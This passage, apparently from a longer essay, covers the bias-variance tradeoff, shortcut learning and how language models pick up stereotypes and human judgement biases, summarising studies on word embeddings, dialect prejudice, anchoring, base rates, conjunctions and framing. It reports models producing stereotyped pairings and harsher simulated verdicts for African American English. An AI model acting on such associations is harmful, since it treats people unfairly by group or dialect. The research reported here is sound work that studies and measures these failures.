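The plain average has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 3²/4 = 2.25. Halving the average divides its variance by four, to 0.56. If the true gain is 2 kilograms, the halved estimate will be 1 on average, so its squared bias is 1 and its expected squared error is 1.56. The sceptical gardener does better here, even though her method is wrong on average. But if the true gain is 6 kilograms, her estimate will be 3 on average, so its squared bias is 9 and its expected squared error is 9.56, more than four times that of the plain average.

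Halving the average gives a better estimate when the true gain is below about 2.6 kilograms. The four results alone may not show whether the gain is that small, since an average of 4 would fit a true gain of 2 as well as one of 6. The sceptical gardener is relying on what she knows about other fertilisers. Halving becomes less useful with more data. If the true gain is 2, it helps with up to six plots, but with seven or more the plain average is steady enough to be the better choice.

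### Why less information can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton use the same decomposition to explain why simple heuristics sometimes predict better than complex methods. In one example, they fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends they allowed in the curve, the better it matched the sampled days. Its predictions for other days improved at first, then got worse because the more flexible curves also fitted chance fluctuations, which statisticians call overfitting.

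A further test used an invented place whose true temperature pattern was known. A curve too simple to match that pattern, and therefore biased, predicted temperatures on new days better than a very flexible curve with no bias.

In less-is-more effects, extra information or computation beyond some point makes predictions worse, even if it takes no time or effort. Tallying, for example, counts the clues in favor of each option and ignores how important they are. Across the 20 studies for which Gigerenzer and Brighton report the success of the one-clue heuristic, tallying also predicted better on average than multiple regression, although regression fitted the known data better.

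The one-clue heuristic also did well against more elaborate programs. One task was to use clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, to guess which of two cities is larger. An earlier comparison had found that complex methods did better when they had plenty of data, but it partly tested them on cities from their training data. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, the heuristic outperformed all the others at every sample size.

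Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the heuristic with a more thorough version that also took account of how the clues overlap. The simple version did better in one of their two artificial environments and worse in the other, and both differences came almost entirely from variance rather than bias. The subtitle of their paper, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", is therefore a little misleading. Where ignoring information helped, it did so by making the predictions steadier, not by making them wrong in a particular direction.

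The wider lesson needs two qualifications. First, *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), a reply to Gigerenzer and Brighton, disputes their evidence that most people use these heuristics. The heuristics could still predict well even if few people use them. Second, some modern neural networks have far more parameters than the classical theory recommends and still predict new cases very well. Sterkenburg notes that theorists do not yet understand why. The decomposition still holds for these networks, but a model's size is a poor guide to its variance.

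### Shortcut learning in neural networks

A neural network can also find a shortcut that its developers never intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position and not by shape.

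Both rules fit the training pictures, and the pictures don't show which one the researchers intended. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, the design used for the postcodes, could not have taken this shortcut, because it is built to respond to a shape in the same way wherever it appears. The rule a network learns from the same pictures can therefore depend on its inductive bias.

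The paper gives more serious examples. One program recognised cows in meadows but not on beaches, because it relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Animals do similar things. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly, but they were actually smelling the paint.

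These systems were image classifiers and language models from 2020 or earlier, so their failures do not show how often current systems go wrong. The difficulty with testing, however, applies to systems of any age. If two rules agree on every example in a collection, a test on examples held back from that collection cannot tell them apart, however large the test is. To expose a shortcut, someone has to suspect it and change the conditions, for instance by testing a classifier on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

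### From "some bias is necessary" to "this bias is acceptable"

Every learning program has biases, and none could learn without them. But this is not a reason to dismiss objections to a particular program, because its particular biases may still be harmful.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a similar mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober finds in Hume's argument about induction. Every inference from experience requires some assumption, but it does not follow that all such inferences require the same one. Likewise, Mitchell's argument shows that a program needs an inductive bias, but not that it needs the one it has.

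The admissions program rejected Mary because she was unlike earlier students, who were mostly male. It could instead have relied on the assumption that people with similar academic records will have similar careers, whatever their gender. Either assumption allows the program to score a new applicant, so the need for an assumption does not justify using gender.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all biases are equally good only if all possible problems carry equal weight, in which case the program's scores would be no better than guesses. Anyone who uses the program to choose students already believes that some assumptions suit the world better than others, so a defender of the program can't consistently cite the theorem to dismiss a critic who objects to one of its assumptions.

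A better defence is that this particular bias makes the predictions more accurate. This is at least the right kind of argument, because it depends on evidence about the environment. The sceptical gardener could defend her halving this way if she had records of many disappointing fertilisers. But the admissions records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants like Mary, and testing the program on records held back from training would not supply them.

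A model may accurately predict the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions, which turned out to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. If the earlier decisions favoured men, a tool that favours men may predict them very well. Its accuracy would show only that it had learned to reproduce the recruiters' past decisions, which are what people object to.

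The argument that learning requires bias is even weaker for a judgement bias such as anchoring on random numbers, because a program can lose that bias and still learn. Removing gender from the admissions program, by contrast, still leaves the program relying on some assumption about which applicants are alike. Its developers would have to defend that assumption too, by showing that it suits their actual applicants and treats them fairly.

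## How models pick up stereotypes nobody wrote in

The admissions program that rejected Mary contained no instruction to prefer men. It rejected her because it compared her with earlier students, most of whom were men. Johnson (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias*, explains how this can happen, using a learning method simple enough for anyone to check every step. She then argues that some human prejudice may work in the same way. Other researchers have found stereotypes in language models, including chatbots whose answers reject those stereotypes when someone asks about them directly.

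### A vote among five neighbours

A k-nearest neighbours program classifies a new case by finding the k most similar cases in its training data and applying whichever label most of them have. Johnson begins with a program that tells skis from snowboards by length and width. If four of the five nearest objects are snowboards, it labels the new object a snowboard.

In her next example, an engineer wants to predict whether people are good or bad with computers, and thinks that age is relevant. Suppose she has records of twelve people (the ages here are invented):

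- Good with computers: 19, 23, 31, 45, 58, 71
- Bad with computers: 38, 67, 70, 74, 78, 85

The program now classifies someone aged 72. The five people nearest in age are 71, 70, 74, 67 and 78. Four of them are bad with computers, so the program labels the new person bad with computers too. For someone aged 25, the five nearest are 23, 19, 31, 38 and 45. Four of them are not bad with computers, so the program gives this person the opposite label.

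The program stores twelve ages with their labels, a way of measuring distance, and an instruction to count votes. It has no rule about older people, and if the engineer swapped all the labels, the same code would be biased against young people. Yet it classifies people as if it contained the rule that elderly people are bad with computers. Johnson calls this a truly implicit bias, one that shapes a system's outputs even though the system stores no rule or belief stating it.

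The engineer made the stereotype possible when she chose age as the feature, but she did not write it in. Her choice only gave the program an inductive bias, the assumption that people of similar age have similar skills, which favours neither the old nor the young. The stereotype appears when the program applies that assumption to these particular records. Leaving age out might not remove it, since other features can act as proxies for age.

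### Three ways to end up with such records

Johnson describes three ways the data could come to look like this. The first is bad sampling. The engineer might collect her records at a library on a day when high-school students are teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Her sample would then include unusually capable young people and older people who need an unusual amount of help.

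The second is prejudiced labelling. Someone labelling data may expect older people to be bad with computers, and label them that way even when they are not. Something similar can happen when a program imitates past decisions. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School unfairly rejected women and people with non-European-sounding names. Its developers had written it after carefully analysing how staff chose applicants.

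The third is accurate data about an unjust world. Even in a random sample with honest labels, older people might be worse with computers on average. Johnson stresses that we could infer nothing about their natural abilities from this, because the pattern might result from discrimination.

The twelve records above could have come about in any of these ways, and the program would be the same in each case. More careful work would correct a bad sample or prejudiced labels, but an accurate record contains no mistake to correct, and a program trained on it would still mislabel a 72-year-old who is excellent with computers. Johnson therefore asks whether unproblematic training data about people exist at all.

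### A colleague who denies the stereotype

Suppose an academic helps his elderly colleague Jan join a video call, and explains that elderly people are bad with computers. He has concluded that Jan is bad with computers because Jan is elderly. A second academic also helps Jan, but she can't explain why. She sincerely says that older people are as good with computers as anyone else.

The second academic may have the same belief as the first without being aware of it. Johnson points out that the academic's mind may instead compare Jan with older people she has met, much as the program compares a new case with its neighbours. She would then go straight from "Jan is elderly" to "Jan needs help" without having any general belief about the elderly, even an unconscious one.

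The example shows that a person could be biased in this way. It does not show that people actually are, which is a question for psychologists. Johnson also accepts that the parallel between people and programs may have limits:

- Mental content: some philosophical theories may imply that human thoughts and the states of a program represent things differently, so that the two biases do not have the same content.
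- Responsibility: people can deserve blame for their biases, and a theory of blame may give reasons to put human bias in a separate category.
- Emotion: human biases might turn out to consist partly of feelings, which machines may be unable to have.

She offers the comparison as a starting point and leaves these questions open.

### Stereotypes in word embeddings

The best-known early evidence from real systems came from word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

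In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used these vectors to build a machine version of the Implicit Association Test. In the human test, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. They are usually quicker when categories they associate, such as flowers and pleasant things, share a key. Embeddings have no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test uses cosines instead. It takes two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In the form given in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), the association of a single word w is

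s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose X is "physics" and "chemistry", Y is "poetry" and "dance", A is a list of male words and B is a list of female words. If the four target words have associations of 0.10, 0.06, −0.02 and −0.06, the averages for X and Y are 0.08 and −0.04. Dividing the difference of 0.12 by the standard deviation, about 0.063, gives a d of about 1.9. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test divides the target words into two equal lists in every other possible way and counts how often the difference is larger.

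The effect size d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how far apart they are. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would be the same. A d of 1.9 is therefore close to the maximum of 2 for lists of equal length, but it doesn't show that the difference between the lists is large. The test also systematically overestimates bias, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

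Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured associations between words in embeddings trained on 840 billion words from the web. As Johnson reports, female names were closer to family words than to career words, and male names were closer to science and mathematics than to the arts. Typically African-American names were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Johnson thinks the most likely explanation is that people write this way online. People are also two and a half times more likely to search Google for "Is my son gifted?" than for "Is my daughter gifted?".

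Some of the associations are harmless. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a version of the test that compares how close musical instruments and weapons are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Nobody would want an embedding to treat instruments and weapons alike. The same learning procedure picks up this association and the ones about names, without distinguishing between them.

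*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the embedding test measures a mix of explicit and implicit bias, not only the implicit bias suggested by the name of the human test. This seems right, because web text contains openly stated prejudice as well as associations that its writers never noticed, and both affect the vectors.

### Chatbots that reject stereotypes when asked

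Post-training can remove openly stated prejudice from a chatbot more easily than other kinds. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, one of the best models at the time of testing, looked nearly unbiased on the existing tests. Some of these tests asked questions that the given information could not settle, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

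The researchers then tried a task that does not mention bias. Their prompt lists words such as "home", "wedding" and "management" in random order, and asks the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit it) − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every pairing goes against the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the boy's seven were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

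Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found consistent associations for 19, although the one about sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to score higher.

A high score shows that the model has learned the stereotype and applies it by default. It does not mean that the model would defend the stereotype. The prompt forces the model to choose between two names and gives no other basis for the choice, so a stereotype may be the only pattern available. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want every model to score zero, because a model with no trace of a stereotype might be unable to recognise one in a text.

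They also tested the models' decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended which should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. When it matched a Black and a white candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive, it tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across all the models, bias was weaker in decisions than in word pairs. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, which suggests that their safety training had not taught them to treat the word lists as sensitive.

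Models may be able to recognise this bias afterwards. GPT-4 mostly failed to find it when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own answers. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when asked how it might be wrong.

### The same meaning in two dialects

A word list still names the groups or uses names typical of them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, avoided even that. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, together with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the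 probabilities that the model gave to various adjectives. The two versions mean the same, so any difference must come from the dialect. (They ran a second set of tests with unrelated tweets in each dialect, and the results were similar.)

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, an earlier version of the paper, lists the five adjectives GPT-4 favoured most strongly in each case. When the model was asked openly about African Americans, they were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce this pattern as strongly, so a general preference for standard English cannot fully explain it.

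Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded from Americans, going back to 1933. The comparison is imperfect because the people in those studies chose adjectives for a group that the researchers named, while the models responded to tweets. People might also have chosen more negative adjectives if they had been shown the tweets.

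The dialect also affected decisions. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, and the 12 models included small ones that were already old, so the figures are better evidence that dialect pushes decisions in a harmful direction than of how large the effect would be in practice.

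Human feedback in post-training improved only the open answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, and rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for open stereotypes rose clearly, to 1.05, while the average for hidden ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers note that common sets of feedback data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

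Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aligned but Blind* that such training can even increase indirect bias by making a model less aware of race. If a model does not recognize "black" in a word list as a racial term, nothing prompts it to apply what it has learned about avoiding racism.

### Tests on newer models

If that explanation is right, a model that reasons before it answers should do better, because it has a chance to notice what the task is about. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without a reasoning step. The average scores were:

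| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four had stereotyped associations. Reasoning greatly reduced them in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made almost no difference in the other two. The comparison is most direct for Claude and Gemini, where the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models.

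A second experiment used words like "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but appear in phrases like "cause damage" and "restore peace". The models linked words like "cause" to negative terms and words like "restore" to positive ones. Reasoning did not weaken these links, so it does not simply suppress learned associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover race and gender but not the verb "cause". Companies may have trained these values differently, which would explain why two of the models did not improve.

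Other recent tests have found a similar gap between what models say and what they associate. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias against transgender people when asked directly, but in a word-association test most of them paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones, in both English and Spanish.

This gap does not appear in every study. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated African American English more negatively, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues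 had found much more positive answers when they mentioned race. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's team named a group of people while Kondapally's named only a dialect, which safety training may cover less well.

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave people and models closely matched tests. Straattaal is Dutch mixed with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. The 83 people in the analysis strongly associated it with people from migrant backgrounds, both in a reaction-time test and when asked to rate it. Many of the models did too, and the association was stronger in larger and newer ones.

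In this case the open and indirect answers agreed. One reason may be that the association is partly accurate, since Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant families. The word test cannot distinguish knowledge of this fact from a low opinion of the speakers. Oldenhof and colleagues also warn that "implicit" refers to automatic mental processes in people, but in models it refers only to the indirect way researchers ask.

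### Whether association scores predict behaviour

Psychologists have long argued over what the human association test measures. Apsel and Jones describe growing support over the past decade for the view that scores reflect regularities in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. Bai and colleagues acknowledge mixed findings on how well the scores predict behaviour. Findings are also mixed for language models, where earlier researchers had found little correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in the systems that used them. A sceptic could conclude that word tests on chatbots repeat a method that already works poorly in people.

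Bai and colleagues report that when GPT-4's word-test score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times higher. If the chance was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. But they had designed the decisions to match the word lists, and they gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. Its word pairs were therefore already in the text when it made the decision. Some of the correlation may come from the model continuing the pattern in those pairs, so the result is weak evidence about how it would treat real applicants.

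The objection is weaker against the dialect experiments, which tested decisions directly instead of predicting them from word scores, although those decisions were artificial. A preprint of the Bai study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), makes the more modest claim that association scores are a first indicator of where to look. It also endorses a suggestion from research on the human test to ask under what conditions scores and behaviour correlate, instead of whether they do in general.

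That use of the scores is reasonable, and their predictive accuracy matters less for models than for people. Psychologists need a predictor because they can rarely watch someone make the same decision hundreds of times with only one detail changed. A company that wants to know whether its hiring tool disadvantages speakers of African American English can give the tool the same applications in that dialect and in Standard American English, then compare the results.

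## Human errors of judgement in language models

A hiring tool that scores the same application differently in two dialects has a social bias. Researchers test for judgement biases with the same kind of comparison, but they change an irrelevant number (an anchor), the wording of a choice or the grouping of questions, and they judge the answers by accuracy or consistency. The results vary widely with the bias and the age of the model. The best current models use base rates almost perfectly when a problem states them, and they mostly ignore an anchor if the prompt says it is random. Their performance is harder to assess on questions without an agreed right answer, such as how much risk to take.

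### Building a test

Most tests need a pair of prompts that differ in one respect and a norm for how the two answers should compare. The anchoring test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) is typical. In response to one prompt, the model estimates a quantity. In response to the other, it compares the quantity with a given number before estimating it. As in experiments on people, the bias is the difference between the two estimates, so researchers do not need to know the true value. To find out whether the bias is as strong as in people, they also need human answers to similar questions.

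A gap of 20 means little by itself, because it depends on the units and on how far apart the anchors were. Psychologists therefore use an anchoring index, which dates from 1995. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapts it to logarithms:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

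The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved by the same ratio as the anchors. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so doubling an estimate counts the same for the height of a tower as for the population of a country.

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median answers were 45 after an anchor of 65 and 25 after an anchor of 10. The index is (ln 45 − ln 25) / (ln 65 − ln 10) = 0.59 / 1.87, or about 0.31. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the general range for people.

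### A multiple-choice survey of 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 language models for eight biases. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, and the researchers made 25 versions of each by filling in different details. They gave every version to each model at five levels of detail and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The share of answers that fitted the bias being tested ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

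The rates behind these averages vary widely by bias. o4-mini gave the biased answer to about 6% of framing questions but 28% of anchoring questions. Most models did well on availability bias, for example by recommending a flight even though the user had just heard about a plane crash. Larger models generally did better, though the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

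The figures are hard to interpret as error rates. Several of the example questions offer two options, such as flying or driving, so a program that answered at random would count as biased about half the time. The 57.3% for the smallest model may therefore reflect confusion more than a human-like shortcut. Scoring was also indirect, because the models gave open-ended answers and software inferred their choice from which option they mentioned and whether the words around it were positive or negative.

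Some of the norms are doubtful too. In one example, the user meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress trousers as representativeness bias, since either could be the therapist, but clothes are evidence of occupation. Suppose overalls are ten times as common among electricians as among therapists, and dress trousers are twice as common among therapists as among electricians. The user met one of each, so the base rates are equal, and Bayes' rule gives odds of 20 to 1 that the person in dress trousers is the therapist. A model that makes this choice has not ignored any relevant information, although it would be wrong to sound certain. GPT-4.1 gave the supposedly biased answer to 47% of the representativeness questions, and some of those answers may have been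 sensible guesses.

### Random anchors and reliable sources

Models from 2025 and earlier often showed anchoring. According to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, most of the models it tested were anchored at least as strongly as people, and models that reason before answering did best. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a pricing task in which the anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Sonar did not change their answers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over prices and told the sellers to use anchoring. The models were influenced much as people are.

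Not all researchers found that stronger models resist anchors better. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor. But the study first appeared as a preprint in December 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Jhang tested newer models on 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. In the prompt, Jhang attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and the same number to a reliable reference source in the other. The table shows the average index in each condition. The second column comes from a separate trial of 20 estimates without anchors and gives the share in which the model already knew the answer.

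| Model | Knew the answer | Random anchor | "Reliable" anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 |

Random anchors had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 95% intervals for both models end at or below 0.10, far under the human range. The figures for the two smaller, openly available models are much less precise. The interval for Qwen3-8B runs from −0.2 to 2.2, and the one for gpt-oss-120b from −0.9 to 1.0. One reason is that the high anchor is only 2.25 times the low one, so a tenfold difference between a model's two answers to a question gives an index of 2.8 for that question, even if the anchors did not cause the difference.

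A more serious problem with the second column is that the models may already know the answers. Someone who knows the height of the Eiffel Tower will not change their answer because of a random number, but they might when estimating something unfamiliar. Jhang accepts that a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore both kinds of anchor. But knowledge cannot fully explain why GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers, because the same numbers changed their answers to the same questions when the prompt called the source reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning did not change its answers in either condition, so knowledge may fully explain its results.

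A language model's resistance to anchoring may depend more on its confidence than on its knowledge. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as correct models did. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) adds that unconfident models remain susceptible even when accurate. Resistance to anchors on well-known facts is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a sales forecast or a damages award, where it has less reason to be confident.

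It is also unclear whether following the "reliable" number is an error. The number was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the models could know that only if they already knew the answer, and giving weight to a reliable source is usually sensible. AnchorBench, a 2026 set of tests by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, according to Jhang. A test without this distinction would count reasonable trust as bias.

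### Base rates

Jhang's base-rate problems use the same arithmetic as the earlier medical test example, and one version has the same numbers, so the right answer is again 8.33%. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers from a textbook. All six configurations came within 0.03 percentage points of the right answer on average, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. On a similar problem, most of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer tested were wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

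The models did much worse when the numbers were part of a story. In a follow-up, Jhang gave five models eight short narratives and asked for a single estimate. The answers of gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first, were still nearly perfect. The other four models answered without a reasoning step, and their average errors were 11 points for Gemma 4, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 and 26 for Qwen3-8B. (These averages cover five answer scales, some of them unusual, such as 0 to 13. On the ordinary percentage scale, Qwen3-8B did even worse, with an average error of 37 points.)

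Qwen3-8B can therefore apply Bayes' rule to a clearly stated problem but fail to apply it when the problem looks different. The follow-up did not include GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5, so their near-perfect scores apply only to problems that supply all the numbers. A doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot may not mention how common the disease is. The model then has to identify the base rate as relevant and find it, which none of these problems tested.

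### Conjunctions

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist. People then thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, breaks the rule that A and B together can never be more probable than A alone.

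*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with 553 Americans who each answered 78 questions before the 2020 presidential election. One question was how likely Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each participant and told it to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and state. People broke the conjunction rule, by rating a combination of events as more likely than at least one of its parts, in 58.5% of their judgements, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. The combination was rated above both of its parts in more than a third of the people's errors, but in only 0.5% of GPT-5's.

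The difference was even larger for a simpler rule. If only Trump or Biden can win a state, their chances of winning it should add up to 100%. People's answers missed this total by 25 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's by less than a hundredth of a point.

Several features of the experiment make the comparison less direct. The researchers told GPT-5 to give first impressions. They also let it see only its last seven answers, as a rough equivalent of human memory. In addition, GPT-5 had learned the election result in training. This last problem may be smaller than it looks. GPT-5 gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was evidently not just repeating the result.

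The error rates also mix bias with inconsistency. The researchers counted an error whenever "A and B" was rated even one point more probable than A. Suppose someone thinks two events are almost certain to happen together, so that "A and B" is about as probable as A. If their answers vary randomly by a few points, they will break the rule nearly half the time without any systematic tendency to overrate combinations. People's answers vary more than GPT-5's, so part of the gap between 58.5% and 18.8% may come from GPT-5 being more consistent.

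Jhang measured the average size of the excess instead of how often it occurred. One of the new character sketches describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide. The models rated how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck, and how likely it was that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. When each question came in a separate conversation, Qwen3-8B rated combined statements an average of 13.0 points above the less likely of their parts, and gpt-oss-120b rated them 9.6 points above. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no excess on average, with figures between −1.5 and 0.1.

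When both questions were asked in the same conversation, all the models rated the combined statement lower on average. The difference between the two ways of asking was 2.3 to 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 17 points for gpt-oss-120b. A model that can see both statements can check one answer against the other, but this may not be the only reason for the difference, because putting them in one conversation changes other things too. An average near zero can also hide individual violations in both directions. Jhang's figures therefore do not show that the newest models make fewer conjunction errors than GPT-5.

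### Framing

The largest framing effect in a model comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in NEJM AI in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier asked GPT-4 to answer as 500 different clinicians. When the prompt gave survival statistics for a lung cancer operation, 75% of the answers recommended surgery, compared with 12% when it gave the same statistics as deaths. The 63-point gap was nearly twice the 34 points that earlier researchers had found in physicians.

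GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten scenarios and almost entirely avoided the tenth, base-rate neglect. For example, it always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case description began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the description began with the patient's history of lung disease.

The 500 clinicians were all the same model, and each bias was tested with only one scenario, so the study is smaller than it looks. It shows reliably how GPT-4 responded to that description of that operation, but much less reliably how it would respond to another one. A second model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and in some other cases it was biased in the opposite direction from humans. Both models are from 2023.

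Jhang's follow-up included framing problems with a right answer. Each described two groups by their success rates or by their failure rates, and asked for the overall success rate. The two versions contain the same information, so the answers should be equal. They differed by 7 to 22 points on average in the four models that answered without reasoning, but were the same in gpt-oss-120b, which did reason. Reasoning can remove the framing effect in these problems because simple arithmetic gives the answer. Arithmetic cannot determine whether a patient should have the operation, so these results do not establish how a current model would answer Wang and Redelmeier's question.

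### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. Wang and Redelmeier found an extreme version in GPT-4. The model rated a treatment inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

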